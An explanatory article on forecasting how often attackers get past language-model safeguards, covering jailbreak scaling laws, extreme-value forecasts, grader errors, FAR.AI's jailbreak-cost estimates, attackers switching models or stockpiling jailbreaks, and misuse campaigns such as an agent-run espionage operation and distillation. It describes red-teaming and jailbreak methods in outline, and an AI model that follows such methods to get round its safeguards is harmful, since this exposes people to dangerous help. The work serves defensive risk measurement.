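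A forecast can err in the other direction if it assumes that the share of unbroken requests falls slowly with repeated tries, because it would then underestimate the damage from an unusually good attack. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that this slow decline depends on some requests being almost perfectly safe. If an attack has a 1% chance of breaking even the safest request on each try, at most 0.004% of requests survive 1,000 tries. The paper reports this faster, exponential decline for strong attacks on weaker models, while the decline stayed slow for a stronger model.

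### Traffic that is mostly harmless

A developer watching real traffic sees a stream in which only a small share of prompts, h, is harmful. Feng and colleagues extend their model to such a stream and consider two extremes. Each harmful prompt may pursue a different, randomly chosen request, or all of them may pursue the same one. With M prompts in the stream, the chance of at least one success is

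different requests: 1 − (1 − h × α / (α + β))^M

one request: about 1 − C × (M × h)^(−α)

The formula they print for different requests leaves out h, which would treat every prompt as harmful, so it is restored here.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, one in 10,000 of which is harmful, and α and β are 0.4 and 4 as before. About 100 prompts are harmful, and the expected number of failures is about nine whether those prompts pursue different requests or all pursue the same one. If the requests are different, at least one failure is almost certain. If they are all the same, the chance is about 74%, because that request may be one on which the safeguards rarely fail.

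The harmless prompts affect the result only through M × h, the number of harmful attempts, which is N × k in the basic calculation. So even with the extension, we still need to find out how many people are trying to misuse the model.

### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

Feng and colleagues predict the results of repeatedly trying a fixed set of requests. A developer about to release a model has a different problem, because users will send prompts that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, introduced a method for this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For example, if 100 jailbreak prompts had failed in testing, they wanted to know whether any of 100,000 prompts from the same source would work after release.

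Their starting point is the elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query here is one exact prompt. A pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a query that elicits a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and one that does so once in a billion, but their elicitation probabilities differ by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to define three kinds of risk:

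| Measure | Definition | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among M queries | How reliably the best prompt works |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50% | How common reliable jailbreaks are |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one harmful answer when each of M queries gets one answer | Whether the behaviour appears at all |

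Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Adding up the elicitation probabilities of all the queries in a year gives the expected number of failures for that year.

All three measures depend mostly on the few most dangerous queries, and a small test may not contain any of these. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the worst queries that it does contain. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives conditions under which the highest scores follow a simple pattern, known as a Gumbel tail:

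ln(share of queries above a score) ≈ a × score + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of M queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in M exceeds, which is −(ln M + b) / a. They then convert that score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line puts the most dangerous 1% at elicitation probabilities above 10^(−6), and the most dangerous 0.1% above 10^(−4). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it does so again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. In this example, users may well send a prompt after release that produces a harmful answer once in 60 tries, even though the test probably produced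 none.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment. Sampling enough answers to measure very small probabilities would have taken a lot of compute, so in most experiments they computed the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful sentence or a keyword from it.

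The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. That method gives each of the many ordinary queries as much influence as each of the few dangerous ones, but the ordinary ones provide little information about the extremes.

A factor of ten is already a wide margin, and the average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, and those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Errors for behaviour frequency were also smaller, at about 0.8 orders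 of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal method.

The method overestimates more often than it underestimates. A developer may prefer overestimates, but they can lead to a stricter classifier and more false positives.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained the keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

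### Cheaper estimates of rare answers

The weakest part of this work was its use of a fixed sentence, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that a model gives any answer a grader judges harmful.

The researchers use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers far more often, then correct for the difference. If the altered version gives a particular harmful answer once in 10 tries and the real model gives it once in 10,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from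 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

Angell and colleagues also measured how many failures a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When each model gave only its most likely answer, the share of requests that produced a harmful answer ranged from 0.3% to 16.6% across the models. After 10,000 samples per request, the share that had produced at least one harmful answer ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%.

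They then checked whether the new estimates could predict risk on queries outside the test. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, and randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to the test set and 70% to the deployment set. The test queries predicted well how dangerous the worst deployment query would be. This is limited evidence that the estimates work on unseen queries, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and nearly every request had rewordings in both, so the deployment queries closely resembled queries already measured.

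The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers don't. Angell and colleagues applied it only to single-turn conversations and to models that don't reason before answering. The leading models now work as agents over many steps, and extending the method to them would require simulating how users respond.

### What the forecasts assume

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and deployment queries from the same source, and nobody in their experiments changed a query after seeing it fail. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model and that they did not study such shifts. The main limit on all these forecasts is that they can correct for the small size of a test but not for kinds of prompts that the test didn't contain.

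Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In one of Angell and colleagues' examples, Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request harmfully. For the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings, none designed as an attack, the chance was about one in five. An attacker who looks for a more effective wording and keeps using it will soon be sending queries very unlike a random sample from the test.

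The system being forecast also changes. Franco's revised version of the study (2026) adds a newer model, Fable 5.1. On the two types of attack that all three models faced, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model for the second round, so some of the increase may come from better attacks. Either way, a forecast for Fable 5.1 based on Fable 5's rate would have been too low by a factor of about three.

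Another problem is how far the forecasts must extrapolate. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. But going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice the range they tested, and a line fitted to ten points may not stay straight that far. Their proposal to repeat the forecast during deployment, with real queries, is more convincing because it shortens the extrapolation and accounts for changes in what users send.

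These methods are therefore best suited to estimating p in ordinary weeks. In the earlier example with 50,000 attempts a year, ordinary weeks produced 5 failures in total and a single week with a circulating jailbreak produced 48, so a forecast could predict the 5 correctly and still miss most of the year's failures.

### Grading errors grow with repetition

All of these methods need a grader to identify harmful answers, and they sample far more answers than an ordinary test. If the grader mislabels 1% of failed attempts as successes, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one false success on a request is 63% in 100 tries and almost 100% in 1,000.

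This would distort both forecasting methods. Under the Beta model, no request would appear unbreakable, because every request would seem to succeed about 1% of the time. The distortion would be greater for the Gumbel-tail method, which uses only the ten highest scores. Suppose a tester samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 safe queries. With a 1% error rate, the ten worst-looking queries would typically show four or more false successes each. The forecast would then start from elicitation probabilities of at least 4% when the true value is zero.

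The rarer real successes are, the more the false ones dominate. Nguyen and colleagues give the general relation:

reported success rate = (share of real successes detected × true rate) + (false-success rate × (1 − true rate))

If 0.1% of attempts to get past a safeguard succeed, and the grader detects 90% of those successes but mislabels 1% of failed attempts as successes, the reported success rate is about 1.1%, eleven times too high. Only about one in twelve reported successes would be real. A grader accurate enough to compare weak models can therefore be useless for measuring a strong safeguard.

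Attackers' software can make this worse by searching for answers that the grader will count as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that attacks that generate many candidate answers may accumulate false positives, so a new attack with a higher success rate may only be better at exploiting the grader.

In Franco's study, a fast automatic scorer guided the attacks and flagged apparent successes, and a panel of three models then voted on each one. The panel was not fully independent of the scorer, because Qwen3.7 Max served as both the scorer and one of the three judges for the most successful type of attack. In the study's original version, from June 2026, a majority of the panel confirmed 1,620 successes on Opus 4.8 and 702 on Fable 5. Franco doesn't say how many the scorer had flagged.

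The revised version gives the share of apparent successes that a stricter panel confirmed for each type of attack, which allows a rough estimate of how many the scorer flagged. Not counting the simplest attacks, which rarely worked, it must have flagged about 3,800 on Opus 4.8 and 1,300 on Fable 5. If the original panel judged the same answers, it confirmed about 40% of them for Opus 4.8 and about half for Fable 5. A yearly estimate based on the scorer alone would have been roughly twice as high.

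The three-judge panel was itself too lenient. One judge confirmed 99–100% of the answers it reviewed, so an answer needed only one more vote to pass. Franco's revised version uses five judges and requires four of them to agree, which reduced the confirmed successes to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and 620 for Fable 5. The share that survived varied too much for a single correction factor to work, from 15.5% for one type of attack on Opus 4.8 to 93.8% for another on Fable 5.1.

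These counts can't be used directly in N × k × p either. In the original version, the most successful type of attack worked on 6.1% of requests to Fable 5, but each attempt was an automated search that could try many prompts. The tests also left out some safeguards that a product may have around the model, such as output filters and monitoring, and Franco expects these to lower the success rate in real use.

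The five judges gave very different verdicts on the same answers. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of them harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0%, so switching between these two alone would change a yearly estimate by a factor of more than three.

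## What a jailbreak costs and when attackers use it

The cost of a working jailbreak affects how many people attack a model and which model they choose. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated that cost for four leading models by running the same attacks against each.

### One set of attacks on four models

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 more requests and then on the full set of 72, where FAR.AI applied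 its 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of the automatic grader's verdicts, they found it had missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that rate, a combination that works on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and miss the threshold. Without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests within ten tries, while none of the other three models answered more than one.

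For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of random combinations that are universal jailbreaks. That is far below Grok's 6.3%, but 0.3% of 100 million combinations would still be 300,000 jailbreaks.

### The cost formula

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the amount FAR.AI spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one and can stop there. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost for someone who takes combinations in random order, screens each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes:

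expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × duplication factor

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for the text that the model reads and writes. The attacker screens each combination with 8 attempts and makes another 95 on those that pass, for a total of 103. If a share s of combinations pass the screen, the average is 8 + 95s attempts per combination. With 103 attempts, the attacker will accept about 80% of combinations whose true success rate is 85%, but only 5% of those at exactly 75%. The number of combinations tried is the number in the pool divided by the sum of every pooled combination's chance of passing both stages.

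Suppose an attempt costs two cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, and the chances of passing both stages add up to 20 over a pool of 1,000 combinations. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts on each of 50 combinations, which costs $17.50 before applying the duplication factor.

That factor raises the estimate when the successful combinations are variations on one idea. FAR.AI first sets aside the building blocks that every combination uses. It then measures the similarity of two combinations by dividing the number of remaining blocks they share by the number that appear in either. If n combinations are equally good and every pair has similarity r, the factor is 1 + (n − 1) × r. Ten such combinations with a similarity of 0.5 therefore count as fewer than two distinct jailbreaks, and the estimated cost is multiplied by 5.5.

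Similarity among working jailbreaks doesn't seem to affect the cost of finding the first one. An attacker who tries combinations at random will find one that works just as soon, on average, whether or not the working ones resemble each other. Similarity matters once the developer reacts, because one fix may then disable all of them. A yearly estimate could therefore leave similarity out of the cost of the first jailbreak and include it in the cost of a replacement.

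With the factor included, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where FAR.AI found nothing by random search on either model. Grok is the weaker model by both the formula and the simple averages, but the two methods rank its domains differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, but under the formula it is the most expensive of the four, at $206.

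The dollar amounts also depend on how certain the attacker wants to be. Timm and colleagues varied the number of confirming attempts from 21 to 441, and the cost rose roughly in proportion, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. The estimates leave out the attacker's time, building the toolkit and the cost of replacing banned accounts. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker will spend.

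### Lower bounds where nothing was found

If no combination succeeds, the formula divides by zero. FAR.AI then replaces the sum of the chances with 3, again using the rule of three, and reports that a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,200 if one exists. This is a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker would try about 333 on average, but would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100.

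The published bound of $14,200 also looks too high for an attacker who screens combinations first, because FAR.AI gives the same figure for an attacker who skips the screen and tests every combination 103 times. Hardly any combinations pass the screen on a well-defended model, so screening should reduce the work to about eight attempts per combination. If $14,200 is right without the screen, the formula gives only about $1,100 with it.

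Even $14,200 would not deter a well-funded group. Whoever finds a jailbreak can also share it, and if 1,000 people used it, the cost would be about $14 each. A high cost therefore limits how many jailbreaks people find more than how many people use them.

### Skill and adaptive attacks

When the red-teamer chose the combinations instead of picking them at random, the share that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. To find a universal jailbreak for Grok, someone choosing at random would need to try about 16 combinations on average, while the red-teamer would need fewer than two. So p depends heavily on the attacker's skill, although FAR.AI tested only one red-teamer. The red-teamer mostly exploited weak points that random search had already exposed, so developers could cheaply find many of them the same way.

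On Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert did no better than chance. But FAR.AI excluded every attack that learns from the target's responses, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. The zeros are therefore weakest as evidence for the models that appear most robust.

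The gap can be large. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, yet The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal cyber jailbreak in six hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of labour, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's bound for the models it couldn't break. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had mitigated those specific attacks before release, which may be why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks afterwards. But the institute expected further testing to uncover similar attacks.

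These attackers are unusually practised. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the leaderboard, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave gave a longer estimate, that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The time needed changes quickly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the first in about ten minutes with a public attack and needed more than seven hours for the second. For one model, breaking the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies added that the team's attacks had become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress.

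Much simpler adaptation can also raise the success rate. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, testers succeeded with 2.74% of single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 and 24.68% of attacks that continued over several messages. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 2.19% and 11.16%. On all three of Amazon's Nova models, however, the success rate was lower for the longer attacks. The multi-message rates are per conversation, so any estimate that uses them must count k in conversations.

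### Moving to the weakest model

An attacker who can't break one model can try another. In the November 2026 contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Suppose these were the only two models, and attackers made 50,000 attempts a year with these success rates:

| Situation | Failures on the stronger model | Failures on the weaker model | Total |
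|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers split their attempts evenly | 75 | 2,850 | 2,925 |
| All attackers move to the weaker model | 0 | 5,700 | 5,700 |
| The weaker model improves to 0.3%, and attackers split evenly again | 75 | 75 | 150 |

The stronger model's failures go from 75 to zero and back to 75 while its safeguards stay the same. The year it has zero failures is also the year with the most failures overall. A developer that wants to predict its own failures therefore has to predict what its competitors will do.

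Attackers will switch to a weaker model only if it can do what they need. Someone who wants a simple phishing email can use almost any model, while someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software may need the most capable one. If a leading developer improves its safeguards, the attackers who stay are likely to be more skilled and persistent than those who leave. N falls, but k and the average p may rise, so halving N could reduce failures by much less than half.

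Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far better safeguards at other companies can reduce the total. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but a public jailbreak for the previous model worked unchanged on all of them after about 15 minutes of effort. DeepSeek can't patch copies already downloaded. Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model, and he expected misuse to move to such models if all US developers adopted the best safeguards. Safeguards on closed models would then mainly prevent harms that open models can't yet help with.

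The weakest option can also change within months. In August 2026, the security company F5 ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own security index (*Capability is closing the open-closed gap*, 2026). A later F5 ranking puts a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, third (*CASI and ARS Leaderboards*). An estimate that assumes attackers will go to Grok could be out of date before the year ends.

### Use it now or save it

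Attackers can also choose when to attack. A July 2026 blog post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, models an attacker who has found a strong jailbreak and could save it for a more capable AI system. Waiting makes a working jailbreak more valuable, but it gives the developer time to fix the flaw.

Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which its chance of still working falls by half, and let τ be the time in which AI capabilities double. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, then after a delay of Δ months:

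chance that it still works = 2^(−Δ/h)

value if it works = 1 + Δ/τ

expected value = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The value of an attack rises by the same amount each time capabilities double. An attack that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two.

To find the best delay, compare what the attacker gains and loses by waiting a little longer. The value grows at a proportional rate of 1/(τ + Δ) per month, which slows as the delay lengthens. The chance of survival shrinks at a constant rate of (ln 2)/h. Waiting pays until the two rates are equal, which happens when τ + Δ = h/ln 2. Therefore

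best delay = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative

Since h/ln 2 is the average lifetime of a jailbreak with half-life h, the attacker should wait only if that lifetime is longer than the capability doubling time, τ. The post uses a τ of about 4.3 months, based on measurements by the AI evaluator METR of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, so a jailbreak is worth saving only if its half-life is more than about three months.

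| Half-life | Best delay | Chance that it still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 39% | 7.8 |

With a six-month half-life, waiting gains the attacker only about 22%, and a little impatience removes that advantage. If the attacker values money half as much when it arrives six months later, the effective half-life falls to three months, leaving almost no reason to wait.

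The result is also sensitive to τ. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months. With a six-month half-life, the best delay is 4.0 months under the newer estimate and less than a month under the older one.

The assumption that value rises linearly matters even more. If value doubled whenever capabilities did, the expected value would be 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h). With a half-life of six months and τ at 4.3 months, this keeps growing with the delay, so the attacker would wait forever. If today's models can already do everything the attacker wants, there is no reason to wait. The 4.4-month delay therefore shouldn't go into a forecast, but comparing a jailbreak's lifetime with the pace of AI progress is still useful.

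The model applies only to attackers who plan ahead. It doesn't cover people who copy public jailbreaks, since they have nothing secret to save. The post calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. If light use rarely leads to discovery, a strategic attacker could also use a jailbreak a few times now and still keep it for later. The model doesn't allow for this because it treats use as a single event.

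It also assumes that developers fix the jailbreaks they discover. If they don't, as in the DeepSeek case, an attacker loses nothing by using a jailbreak immediately, because it will still work on the next model. If they improve their safeguards so broadly that even secret jailbreaks soon stop working, saving one is pointless. Stockpiling makes most sense when developers fix the jailbreaks they discover but leave most other weaknesses in place.

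### How long secret flaws last

The post cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that exploits for undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years before someone discovers and discloses the flaws. With that half-life, the optimal wait in the timing model is nearly seven years. But five years is probably much too long for h, the half-life of a jailbreak, because AI developers frequently replace their models and update their classifiers, while a software flaw can remain in the same code for years.

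Other software studies measure how long a flaw stays usable after its discovery. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found a median of 117 days between the disclosure of a flaw in Apache's software libraries and the first release without it. *Aftershock* (2026) followed fixes from the Linux kernel to Android, which is built on it. The fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach Android's monthly kernel versions and 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, though the Pixel figure rests on only eight cases. A company that runs its own AI model can avoid the delay in getting fixes to users' devices because it can change the model's safeguards for all users at once. This shortens the time a jailbreak stays usable after the company discovers it, but doesn't help with jailbreaks the company hasn't noticed.

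A secret jailbreak also has to keep working on new models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests and tested them all on the same jailbreak prompts. When two models differed only in the random order of their later training, including the safety training, the same attack template out of 91 worked best on both in 67% of pairs. When the models came from separate pretraining runs, this happened in 27% of pairs.

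An attacker needs a jailbreak that still works after retraining, even if it is no longer the best one. Chang and colleagues also took the 10% of prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on models from other pretraining runs. The prompts worked about 93% as often as on the original model, and 92% as often when the training data differed too. Retraining alone may therefore do little to shorten h. The experiment used very small models without separate classifiers and counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so it probably overstates how well jailbreaks carry over to the leading systems.

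0DIN found that 130 known jailbreaks still worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. If the 91 were all among the 130, then 70% survived one release, which implies a half-life of about two releases. With releases three months apart, the half-life h would be about six months. This is a rough estimate for those systems, and secret jailbreaks may last longer than the reported ones that 0DIN tests.

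If h is around six months, some attackers have a reason to wait, and they may all wait for the same release. Suppose attackers find one jailbreak a month and save them all for a model due out in six months. With a six-month half-life, about four of the six would still work on release day. The developer would see no jailbreaks for six months and then about four on release day.

Six months without observed attacks could also mean that the safeguards are strong or that attackers have moved to a weaker model. Red-team results help distinguish these explanations. If experts can still find a universal jailbreak in six hours, as they did with GPT-5.5, the lack of observed attacks is poor evidence that the safeguards are strong.

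## Counting attackers from reported misuse campaigns and account bans

Red-teamers can measure p by testing, but N and k depend on what people do outside the tests. The closest public evidence comes from AI companies, which publish figures on the accounts they ban and case studies of the operations they disrupt.

### What the ban totals count

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The earlier totals come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

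| Period | Accounts Anthropic banned |
|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million |

The number of attackers probably didn't rise nearly eightfold in six months. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, so banning someone in Shanghai who wants help with homework can add as much to the total as banning someone who wants malware. The two oldest pages mention only violations of the usage policy, so the later totals may cover more kinds of violation.

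Some bans are also mistakes. Of the 398,000 users who appealed in the first half of 2026, 42,000 won, or 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. The true error rate is probably above 0.4%, because some wrongly banned users never appeal, and below 11%, because people who run fake accounts have little reason to appeal.

*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives a much smaller count that is closer to what we need. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025, and we can't tell how many of those outside the study belonged to cyberattackers.

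The mix of attackers also changed during the study. Anthropic rated 33% of them as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second, so the expected harm could have risen even if N had stayed the same.

Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that the study recorded 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account. These actions are attack techniques that Anthropic observed, such as writing malware. One technique may take a single request or hundreds, so using 17 as k would be a mistake.

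Threat reports count operations rather than accounts. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. Its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts without giving the number of accounts in either. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation.

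Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from the previous nine months and says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The number of published cases therefore depends partly on what a company chooses to describe. OpenAI's count averages two networks a month and Anthropic's averages 1.9 million accounts a month, and neither is a usable estimate of N.

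### One group and thirty targets

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to break into the computer systems of about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. The AI did 80–90% of the work in the campaign.

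N is 1 here, but k could be 1, 30 or several thousand, depending on whether an attempt means the whole operation, one target or one request to Claude. Suppose the group made 5,000 requests and five of the thirty intrusions succeeded, a success rate of 17% per target. Multiplying that rate by the number of requests would predict about 830 intrusions instead of five. Safeguard failures probably numbered in the thousands, though, since Claude must have complied with most of the requests to do most of the work.

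Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Even at the corrected speed, an agent can make far more attempts than a person. At two requests a second it makes 7,200 an hour, compared with 80 to 115 for participants in Anthropic's bug bounties. People had to step in for perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign, so their available time barely limited k.

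The case is little help in estimating how many accounts such a group needs. Anthropic wrote in its full report that it banned accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation, but didn't say how many.

### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

By contrast, the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic prohibits others from copying Claude this way. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

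If each company is one attacker, N is 3 and k is about 5.3 million exchanges. If each account is one attacker, N is 24,000 and k is about 670. Either unit gives the same total of 16 million exchanges, as long as N and k both use it. Multiplying 24,000 accounts by 5.3 million exchanges per company would give 128 billion, which is 8,000 times the correct total.

The 16 million exchanges also shouldn't go into an estimate of, for example, safeguard failures involving chemical weapons. Most of the requests were for tasks such as coding and data analysis, which Claude routinely does for ordinary customers. The requests broke the rules because of who was asking and why, so nearly every exchange could succeed without a jailbreak.

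N also depends on whether Anthropic correctly identified who ran the accounts. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time it was published. OpenAI made a similar accusation against people associated with Moonshot in September 2026, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. A wrong attribution could change the number of attackers without changing the number of exchanges.

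Anthropic's September 2026 report describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, by Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total. Four of the cases include enough detail to calculate how heavily each company used its accounts:

| Company and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
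| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Activity per account varies by a factor of about 150, so we can infer very little about the number of attempts from a count of banned accounts. There can also be more attackers than banned accounts, because several attackers can share an account. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, criminals attacked organisations for about three weeks using an API key (a credential that gives software access to a model) stolen from one of their victims.

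The same report has a rare example of a real attacker adapting. One company sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Suppose 12 of the 12,000 worked, and the attacker then made a million requests with a 90% success rate. The average p would be 0.1% during the initial search and 89% across all the requests. A developer who measured p only during the search would expect about 1,000 failures in total, but there would be about 900,000.

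### The attackers nobody detects

All these figures cover only attackers that a company noticed. If it detects a share d of them, then

N = number of attackers detected / d

If a company detects 200 attackers in a year, the total number of attackers, N, is 400 if the detection rate, d, is 50% and 4,000 if d is 5%. We can't tell from the count alone which total is right.

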